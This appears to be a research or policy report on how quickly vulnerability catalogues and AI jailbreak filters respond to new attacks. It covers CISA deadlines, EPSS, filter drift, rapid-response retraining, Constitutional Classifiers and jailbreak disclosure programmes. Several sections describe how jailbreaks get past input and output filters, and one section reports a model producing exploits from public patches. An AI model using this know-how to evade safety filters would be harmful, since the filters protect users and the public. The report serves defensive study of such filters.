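|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
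| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Evidence of an attack shortens the deadline in every row except the last, where an agency has three days to fix the flaw even if nobody has ever attacked it. In that row, CISA is acting on a threat model alone. This fits the test for acting early, *p* × *H* > *C*, because a small probability is enough when the possible harm is very large. The directive also lets an agency leave an unlisted flaw on an internal system until the next major upgrade if attackers cannot automate its use, even if the flaw would give them total control.

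FedRAMP goes further, requiring a cloud company to assume that an attacker can automate an attack unless the company has evidence to the contrary. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait, rather than on whoever wants to act, as a published-evidence requirement does.

### Why MITRE can accept demonstrations

CISA's KEV catalogue leaves out attacks that only researchers have carried out, whereas MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues can include them. This is largely because an unnecessary KEV entry can make every civilian agency install an update at short notice, and updates sometimes break things, while an unnecessary ATLAS entry only wastes some of a reader's time. ATLAS also covers a younger field with fewer public incidents, so requiring real use would probably exclude much of what researchers already know how to do.

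An AI developer could use the evidence levels in ATLAS to decide how strongly to respond to each attack. It might record requests that resemble a laboratory attack, and block them only after the attack has appeared in a realistic exercise or a real incident.

### How long a listing takes

The most important delay is between the first attack and the listing, but the first attack rarely has a reliable date. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for the earliest recorded exploitation of each flaw in their sample. For 2,401 of the 3,756 flaws with a date, that date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 dates came from first-hand observation, nearly all by one network of decoy machines. Another problem is that catalogues add flaws in batches. CISA's catalogue listed 287 on its first day, many of which attackers had presumably been using for years.

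Most studies therefore measure the delay from the date the flaw becomes public. Kjoelen (2026), in *The KEV gap*, examined 740 flaws that CISA listed between the start of 2023 and July 2026. Among the 608 published in 2022 or later, the median wait for listing was nine days. CISA listed 48% of them within a week, but the slowest tenth took roughly ten months or more.

The median rose from six days in 2023 to 14 days in 2026. The grouping may explain part of the rise, because the oldest flaws in the group were under two years old in 2023 and more than four years old in 2026.

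The other 132 flaws were typically five and a half years old when CISA listed them. Kjoelen, head of security at the company Barracuda, takes this as a sign that attackers return to old flaws. Some surely do, but a late listing isn't good evidence of it. For example, CISA listed the flaw behind the Conficker worm in May 2026, although the worm had spread long before the catalogue existed. CISA also warns that a listing does not mean it is seeing current attacks.

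Several companies have compared CISA's dates with their own:

- Embry, in *What 28 Days of Faster Vulnerability Intelligence Is Worth*, compared 376 flaws that appear both in KEV and in a list run by the company VulnCheck. CISA was later by a mean of 28 days and a median of three. The longest gap was 567 days.
- Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* gives a median of ten days from disclosure to CISA's listing, against five days in Tenable's own database.
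- Nucleus Security's *The Exploitability Intelligence Gap* reports earlier warning signs for 22 of the flaws that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026, or 18%. The earliest came 31 days before the listing.

These companies all sell security services, so they have a reason to make CISA look slow. The smallest gap in Embry's data is zero, so CISA never came first, perhaps because VulnCheck copies CISA's additions on the same day. Even so, the typical delay is only a few days. The mean is much higher because CISA took months to add a minority of flaws.

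Even a delay of a few days can be too long. According to CISA's 2021 directive, attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, and half within two days. A nine-day wait followed by a two-week deadline would have been too slow for most of these flaws.

### Predicting attacks instead of confirming them

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes a new score each day for every public flaw.

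The third version, as Jacobs and colleagues describe it, took in 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its age, the maker of the affected product, the words in the flaw's description, mentions on Twitter, whether attack code was public and whether CISA had listed it. It used machine learning to find combinations of these facts that had tended to precede attacks. The training data contained 6.4 million observations of attacks on 12,243 flaws between July 2016 and December 2022.

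Most of those observations came from signature-based sensors, so EPSS was trained mainly on attacks that defenders already knew how to recognise. Version 4, released in March 2025, added other sources such as malware detections. EPSS still can't score unpublished flaws.

The older alternative is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 without estimating how likely an attack is. Jacobs (2025) compared the two on three measures in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*. Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule selects for fixing. Coverage is the share of flaws attacked in the next 30 days that the rule had selected, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that were attacked in that period.

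| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores, up to about the same coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

About 239,000 flaws had a CVSS score. The first rule selects roughly 121,000 of them, of which about 114,000 were not attacked that month. The second selects about 14,000, of which around 7,600 were not attacked. Patching the flaws that were not attacked may still prevent later attacks.

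Jacobs and colleagues found that version 3 of EPSS had a similar advantage at other cut-offs. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 9.1 or more covered 33.5% of attacked flaws, and 6.1% of the fixed flaws were attacked. Using EPSS to choose a similar number of flaws raised those figures to 90.4% and 24.1%. An EPSS cut-off of 0.088 selected 7.3% of flaws and caught 82% of those attacked.

The developers of EPSS produced these figures. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder test. They took 38,368 flaws published between March 17 and the end of 2025 and used each system's scores to select 5% of them, 30 days after publication. Over the following 180 days, CISA listed 40 of the 38,368 flaws. The EPSS selection included 16 of those and the CVSS selection five, while 21 were in neither selection. For flaws published in early 2026, the CVSS selection included four of the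 11 that CISA listed and the EPSS selection three, but 11 cases are too few to settle which system is better.

The test left out 92 flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30. CISA listed another 40 later, so about 70% of the 132 listings came before the prediction. Kjoelen found a similar pattern with a different method. EPSS rose above 0.10 before CISA's listing in only 19% of cases. It rose above 0.10 after the listing in 57%, probably in part because the listing itself feeds into the score.

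When EPSS does give an early warning, it can be valuable. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published on December 19, 2025, whose EPSS score rose from 0.035 after a week to 0.638 after 30 days. CISA listed it 52 days later.

EPSS is only partly auditable. Anyone can download the scores and test them, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did, but according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or code. An administrator therefore cannot find out why a flaw scored 0.638. A fixed cut-off can also have a different effect whenever FIRST changes the model. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released on June 15, 2026, ranks flaws better than version 4, scoring 0.633 against 0.514 on a scale where a perfect model scores 1.

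### From patch to attack in hours

A patch alerts attackers to a flaw that many machines still have. In the past, defenders usually had weeks to install it. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017. In 2020, the security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

AI has made this much faster. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on flaws whose fixes were already public. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, worked on 18 fixes for the Firefox browser. It produced its first working attack in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. The fixes had been visible in Firefox's public code for a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users.

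The same model produced eight complete attacks from a set of 21 Windows flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the model would have finished all eight attacks before any device received the patch.

These were laboratory tests. The Firefox attacks worked against only one component of the browser, and real attackers also have to find targets and avoid detection. But similar reports have come from outside the laboratory. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a security analyst who used a language model to turn a patch into a working attack in half an hour. It also reports that attackers were using a Linux flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure.

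It is less clear how much attackers in general have sped up. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces a chart in which the mean time from a flaw's publication to the first public attack code falls from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those from early 2026. The chart exaggerates the drop, because attack code that takes years to appear cannot yet be counted for flaws published in 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* found that attackers took about as long to exploit flaws in 2025 as in 2024. Anthropic ran its tests after that period, so both findings may be right.

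Cheaper attacks could also make predictions of exploitation less reliable. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that 42% of flaws exploited within a day had an EPSS score below 10%. Microsoft's ratings and EPSS both draw on what human attackers have found worth the effort, which may change once an attack takes an afternoon and costs a few thousand dollars.

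### Does a confirmed attack still come early enough?

A list of confirmed attacks comes too late to help the first victims. It can help everyone else, but probably not soon enough to protect systems that anyone on the internet can reach. Suppose a patch comes out the day a flaw becomes public, CISA lists the flaw after the median nine days, and an agency patches on the last day allowed. Under the old two-week deadline, the agency patches on day 23. If the deadline is three days after the listing, it patches on day 12. If the deadline is three days after publication, it patches on day 3. Shortening the deadline saves 11 days, and not waiting for evidence of an attack saves another nine.

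CISA has dropped that need only for the most dangerous combination of conditions. This seems sensible, because treating every published flaw this way would overwhelm the agencies, and most flaws are never attacked. Confirmation also remains useful after the first attacks. Agencies can use it to decide which old flaws to fix first and, under the new directive, where to look for intruders who got in before the patch.

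Unlike a federal agency, an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user of that service by updating a filter once, without waiting for thousands of administrators to install anything. Deployment then makes up little of the evidence lag, so waiting for a confirmed attack would make up a larger share.

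## How fast jailbreak filters go out of date

An AI company can update a filter for all its users at once, but only if someone notices that the filter has started to miss attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a filter gets worse without updates. A classifier trained on one month of jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023 missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

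A universal jailbreak that gets through once will probably get through again, and anyone who hears about it can use it for other requests, so a miss rate of 5.5% is more serious than it may sound.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

The data set contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, including Reddit and Discord. Piet and colleagues relabelled these because many of the original labels were wrong.

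The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 different jailbreaks, with their vote counts, from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. They drew ten for each day and paired each draw with its own harmful request. They weighted about half the draws towards the jailbreaks with the most votes, which a novice would probably find first, and the rest towards those gaining votes fastest. The test therefore repeats a few popular jailbreaks many times. Real users probably do the same, but nobody has checked how closely the mixture matches real traffic.

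The results depend on which false-positive rate the operator accepts:

| Filter | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless queries would block about 197 out of 19,650, while a 0.1% rate would reduce that to about 20. The lower rate is the more realistic target for a large service because harmless requests far outnumber jailbreaks.

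These are averages over the whole period. Those for the filter trained once have a margin of error of two percentage points, so at the 0.1% rate it may have missed between about 2% and 6% of jailbreaks on average. In the last month, it missed 2.5% at the 1% rate and 5.5% at the 0.1% rate, while the filter retrained on its own labels missed 0.3% at both.

### How a filter can label its own training data

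Each week, Piet and colleagues had the current filter label that week's requests. They treated the labels as correct and trained a new filter on all the data so far. Nobody checked the labels after the first month, yet the filter did as well as one retrained on human labels.

Training each new filter on the previous filter's labels works when jailbreaks change gradually. Suppose a filter gives each request a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A familiar jailbreak scores 0.95 and a slightly altered version scores 0.8. The filter still labels the altered version correctly, so the next filter trains on it and scores it 0.95 as well. A further alteration that would have scored 0.4 with the original filter might now score 0.8.

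The filter might give a wholly new kind of jailbreak a score of only 0.1 and label it harmless. Retraining on that label would train the next filter to let it through. Piet and colleagues tested their self-labelling filter on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data. The filter caught 14% of one kind and 10% of the other, counting only attacks that drew a harmful answer from the model.

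Self-labelling also works poorly when the filter starts with too few human labels. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the retrained filter missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.0% without any retraining. They also tried to reduce computation by retraining only on the half of the data where the filter was least certain. At the same false-positive rate, misses rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, presumably because more of those labels were wrong. They ran each variation only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

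A strict published-evidence requirement would forbid these weekly updates, since they rely on private traffic and cite nothing. But the 76 jailbreaks used in the simulation all came from a public website, and a developer could have cited each one as soon as it appeared. The filter in this data set went out of date mainly because nobody retrained it, not because the jailbreaks were secret.

### Testing whether a suspect prompt works

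To catch new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded:

1. A separate classifier checks the model's answer. The monitor continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the particular request.
3. The monitor combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

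At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts, which is worse than the self-labelling filter. But it caught 79% of one kind of computer-generated attack and 51% of the other, compared with 14% and 10% for the filter. The monitor's performance also did not decline over the ten months.

The monitor cannot prevent the first use of a jailbreak, because it needs the model's answer to detect it. Piet and colleagues suggest that human analysts review its alarms and add any new jailbreaks to the filter's training data.

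An alarm from this monitor is much easier to audit than one from an ordinary anomaly detector, because the monitor leaves a record of the jailbreak working on several other requests. If the developer published that record, it would count as a published demonstration.

An outsider who tried to repeat the demonstration might still fail. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes a test of 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked against a small Llama model. A single change to the date stated in the model's instructions, with nothing else changed, caused up to 32% of them to fail. A critic could easily conclude that a cited attack no longer works and ask the developer to drop the rule. To prevent this, the citation should give the original test's settings, including the date in the model's instructions.

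### Attackers who respond to the filter

The 2023 figures probably understate how quickly a filter fails against a determined attacker. Nearly all the tests used single-message jailbreaks written by people, and Piet and colleagues assumed that nobody was adjusting prompts to get past their filter. They also dated each simulated jailbreak from its most popular day, which leaves out the period when only a few people knew about it. Better data are hard to find. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also used real jailbreaks, but inserted them at a chosen point in a stream of requests instead of following attacks by date.

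Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted in *Rapid Response* that people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. They therefore assumed that attackers would get through, and tested how well a developer could recover after seeing an attack. They gave the defender a few successful examples of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations, and the defender used these to update the filter.

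The best method was to retrain a classifier on the variations, which took only one example of each kind of attack. Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose. Without the variations, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when the defender used all of them.

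Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns, similar to the signatures used in computer security. After one example, these patterns cut the success of the same attacks more than fifteenfold, but they were much less effective against altered versions of them.

A persistent attacker can still succeed after a 93.6% reduction in the attack success rate. If an altered attack used to work half the time, it would now work 3.2% of the time, and someone who made 22 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response suits harms that build up over many uses, but may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious damage.

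The experiments also start when the defender already has an example and is ready to act. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) gives some idea of how people behave in practice, using a game in which players write instructions to protect a model and try to break each other's defences. The defeated player came back within a week after only 27% of 12,531 successful attacks. Among those who came back, 32% had a changed defence in place within an hour, but 15% had already used the same kind of attack on someone else. A company with staff on call should do better than a casual player, but the attack can still spread as quickly as the fix.

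### A commercial filter that updates within a day

The Chinese security company Sangfor has used a form of rapid response since April 2026 to update the filter it sells to businesses. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training examples in five hours, check and select them in three, and retrain the filter in six. The whole update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs another round of training. Sangfor's staff previously took 40 to 90 hours to do the same job by hand.

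From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which staff handled after the system failed twice.

The 16 hours do not include the time before anyone notices the threat. One of the system's detectors looks for conversations on unfamiliar subjects, but it alerts staff only after finding at least 30 similar ones.

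Once drafting is this fast, publication makes up most of the remaining evidence lag. Cutting drafting from 14 days to one shortens the hypothetical 111-day timeline in the first section to 98 days, 60 of which are spent on publication. Sangfor learns about attacks from customers and its own tests as well as from papers and forums. Under a published-evidence requirement, it could not act on a customer's report until someone had published the attack.

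Ming and colleagues distinguish between jailbreaks that disguise a familiar request and requests for a kind of harm that the filter has never covered. Sangfor's original filter handled both badly, but in opposite ways:

| New threat | Harmful requests caught, before and after the update | Harmless requests wrongly flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar harm disguised as role-play | 97.4% → 97.7% | 66.9% → 1.7% |
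| A new harm, help with gambling | 42.6% → 98.9% | 17.8% → 1.5% |

An outdated filter can block too much as well as too little. The role-play update hardly changed how many attacks the filter caught, but it made the filter usable for people who write harmless role-play.

Filters that look for unusual requests can miss new harms. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a filter that flags unfamiliar prompts and learns from them. When Ming and colleagues tried it on two new kinds of misinformation, it never adapted, because the requests used ordinary language and did not look unusual.

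### Filters built from published attacks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that nearly follows a published-evidence requirement. The filter searches for new papers and data sets on jailbreaks, for example once a week, adds examples and summaries to a library, and compares each request with that library. An outsider could in principle trace many of its blocks to a particular paper or data set.

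In a test on an older open model, the system detected 93.9% of jailbreaks, compared with 72.0% for Meta's filter, Llama Guard 4. It also wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with Llama Guard's 0.1%, and took about seven seconds to check each request. Most of the attacks were well known, so the library probably covered them. The system detected between 70% and 91% of attacks of two kinds whose wording varies more between attempts.

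GuardrailAgent also adds a jailbreak prompt to its library when its input check misses the prompt but its output check catches the harmful answer. Chang and colleagues tested this starting with an empty library and no access to published sources. The detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. A developer allowed to use its own failures as evidence can therefore get much of the protection without waiting for a paper, at least when attackers keep using the same few methods.

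A filter that relies on public examples may fit them too closely. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared how filters handled 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Every filter did substantially worse on the new prompts. But these were also less openly harmful, so novelty may not explain the whole gap.

A filter can go out of date even without a new attack. Some classifiers work from another model's numerical representation of a text, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that a very small update to that model can break them without warning. The paper recommends retraining the classifier after every update. Under a strict evidence requirement, a developer would have no attack to cite to justify retraining.

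### Filters built from a list of harms

Anthropic's classifiers start from the content that the company wants to block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain the method in detail. For chemical weapons, the "constitution", or list of permitted and forbidden content, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Developers turn it into a filter in four steps:

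1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for the categories on the list.
2. Developers expand this collection by translating and rephrasing the examples and by adding known jailbreak techniques. They also add harmless examples from other sources.
3. They train one classifier on requests and another on answers.
4. When the filter is in use, the first classifier checks each request. The second checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

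The permitted half of the list keeps the filter from blocking everything on a sensitive subject.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their filter. Human attackers tried to break the first, a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. It estimates that about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, so it was far too strict for everyday use.

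The second version covered only chemical weapons and was tested against automated attacks instead of paid attackers. It blocked 95% of them, while the model's safety training alone blocked 14%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The first version, which withstood 3,000 hours of human attacks, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run.

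Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that a bug bounty programme turned up one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then found further weaknesses in a newer version of the same design. Some attacks got a forbidden request past the input filter, and others got a disguised answer past the output filter, which had no access to the request.

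Their main remedy was a single filter that reads the request and the answer together. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for ways to use it less. The final system begins with a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute to read the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

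Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
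| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The new design's effect on refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the newer version of the old design in the table had a rate of only 0.073%. Different training and settings probably account for most of the drop.

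The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. If the final system had been no better than separate filters, attackers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty rules between some of the tests.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, though someone still could. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the small-then-large system either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

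A filter that refuses fewer harmless requests is easier to justify using before an attack. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and every request the filter refuses is harmless. As in the earlier example, a wrong block costs $2 and the filter would prevent $80,000 of harm a day if the threat is real. Refusing 44% of requests would cost $880,000 a day, which is more than the filter could save. Refusing 0.38% would cost $7,600 a day, so blocking would be worthwhile if the threat had more than a 9.5% chance of being real. Refusing 0.05% would cost $1,000 a day, which lowers that threshold to 1.25%.

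### Evidence about the harm and evidence about the attack

Anthropic could write its list of forbidden chemical-weapons content before anyone had attacked the filter. A new jailbreak may disguise the request, but the attacker still wants the same information. The list works somewhat like a security rule written for a software flaw, which can cover attacks nobody has invented yet. When attacks change, a rule tied to a harm can still rest on the same evidence, without the new evidence that a rule tied to one attack would need.

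Public records showing that chemical weapons kill people would satisfy a lenient published-evidence requirement, which only needs evidence that the content is dangerous. A strict requirement would also need evidence that a chatbot's answers make an attack more likely or more deadly, and for that the developer may have only private tests or a threat model.

The published failures suggest that evidence of a harm can justify a filter but is not enough to keep it working. In the attacks on Anthropic's separate filters, the classifiers failed to recognise content that was already on the forbidden list. Anthropic already had a reason to block that content, but it had to study the attacks to improve the filter. A sensible requirement would probably let a developer cite evidence of the harm once and then change how it detects that harm without a new citation each time.

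Sangfor's trouble with gambling had a different cause, because its filter had never covered the subject. Adding gambling extended the rule to a new harm, so it seems reasonable to ask for new evidence. Neither kind of evidence is relevant when a problem can be fixed without a new rule. During the bounty programme for Anthropic's prototype, for example, a software error let users see a little more of an answer after the filter had flagged it, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak.

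How long a developer can wait for evidence of an attack also depends on the harm it could do. If a jailbreak only makes a model write insults, the developer can wait for an example and retrain the filter within a day. If it helps someone build a weapon, the first success might matter much more. Sharma and colleagues reply that building a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs many good answers. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of success at each of ten steps, they would complete all ten only about 0.6% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could retry the failed ones or look up the answers elsewhere.

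A rule tied to a harm can also be much too broad, and publishing the list does not show how broad it is in practice. Sharma and colleagues retrained their prototype using the same list but better methods, and the share of ordinary traffic it refused fell from about 44% to 1.74%. Anthropic chose a wider blocking margin for Fable 5, which raised the share of ordinary traffic refused. An outsider auditing such a filter would need its refusal rates on different subjects as well as the list.

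## How jailbreaks are reported, fixed and published

Before a developer can cite a jailbreak, someone has to publish it, and a responsible finder usually waits until the developer has fixed it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells a product's maker about a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has arranged this for software flaws since 1988. When Anthropic finds a serious flaw in someone else's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days or once a patch is out, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. It allows 45 days for lesser flaws.

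A published-evidence requirement reverses the order of fixing a jailbreak and then publishing it. The fix is often a change to a filter, which is a safety rule, so the developer would have to wait for publication before making it. If the finder is also waiting for the fix before publishing, the jailbreak stays unfixed and unpublished until the agreed period runs out.

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak and agrees to keep it secret for up to 45 days, and the developer needs one day to retrain its filter. Under coordinated disclosure, the developer changes the filter on day 1, so the method no longer works when it becomes public. If the developer has to wait for published evidence, the method becomes public on day 45 and the developer changes the filter on day 46. Anyone who had found the same jailbreak independently can use it for 45 more days, and everyone else can use the published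 method for one day.

Preparing the update during the wait would remove the last day of delay but not the 45 days before it. People other than researchers may also be looking for jailbreaks during that time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

The researcher could publish only the fact that a jailbreak exists, which would be much safer. Outsiders could not check the claim, although a lenient reader might accept it as evidence.

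### Where a finder can send a report

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI. The report included screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes model problems. The company asks people who find them to email its safety team. Barton-Cooper did so and received only an automated reply, with no indication of whether anyone had graded the finding or would fix it.

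Other large developers also exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. Google excluded them in October 2023 (Google, 2023), and did so again two years later when it launched a separate bounty for its AI products (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). That programme's top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data. Google considers a reward programme unsuitable for problems with a model's content, and prefers that users report these inside the product, where reports can include details of the model and the conversation. It has also argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

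Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues partly support them, though some altered attacks still got through. Google is probably right that no single fix ends the problem. That may be a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak as a separate bug, but it does little to justify having no suitable way to report one.

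Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting options. One was a thumbs-down button, which lets the user label an answer unsafe but sends no acknowledgement. The other was a legal form for explaining why the answer is unlawful in the user's country, with no guarantee of action. Neither had a place to describe the jailbreak method, which an engineer would need to know to fix the vulnerability.

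OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March but excluded jailbreaks, for reasons similar to Google's. It may still reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and it runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological risks.

Under terms dated May 2026, Anthropic's public bounty covers only flaws in its infrastructure and code, and the company gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. It promises bounty participants an acknowledgement within three business days and protection from legal action if they act in good faith. It is unclear whether either promise covers a jailbreak reported by email. The legal protection matters because testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's usage policy.

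Open channels also attract weak reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes technology companies' complaints that large numbers of poorly researched, AI-written bug reports make real flaws harder to find. Anthropic's bounty terms require a working demonstration and allow the company to close theoretical reports written by AI. A similar rule could work for jailbreaks. A developer could automatically test each submitted prompt on a fixed set of forbidden questions and send staff only those that work. Experts would still have to judge whether the answers were accurate enough to be dangerous.

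### What a finder may say afterwards

Three programmes accept jailbreaks directly, on quite different terms:

| Programme | Who can report | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Nothing, under the April 2026 terms |
| Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
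| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | The finding, once the finder has coordinated the timing with Anthropic |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biology questions. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward, but it still requires participants to sign an agreement.

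Anthropic's cybersecurity programme pays nothing but does not require a confidentiality agreement. People who find a jailbreak may also report it to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome these terms and think Anthropic adopted them because of outside pressure after the US government restricted Fable 5, not because the risk was different.

A better reason for some of the difference may be that a software flaw becomes less useful once people install the patch, while instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous after they leak. This justifies keeping prompts and answers secret for a long time, but it does not explain why a finder is never allowed to say that a jailbreak existed and that the company fixed it.

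Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers earlier. It is currently unclear whether a participant in one of the weapons-related bounties may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

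These agreements also give a developer control over the evidence for its own rules. The developer can release a finding to justify a filter that critics object to, or keep a finding secret to avoid a costly filter, since no rule could cite a secret finding.

Strict secrecy may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks privately. Some jailbreakers already post their methods on X instead of signing a confidentiality agreement. Under a published-evidence requirement, a developer could act on such a post at once but could not act on a careful private report until its findings were published.

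### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

A developer usually grades the severity of a report before deciding how quickly to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers do this grading themselves, often by unpublished criteria, so one company may treat a finding as very serious while another shows little interest in it. A company that advertises how well its models resist attack also has a reason to grade findings low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and has found that the developers listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for a fix.

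Fear of lawsuits may make this worse. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks might later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. The motive is plausible, but they do not show that it explains any particular failure to reply, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a shortage of staff to handle reports.

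They want each developer to publish its criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and to let finders appeal to an independent assessor. A developer could overrule the assessor only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

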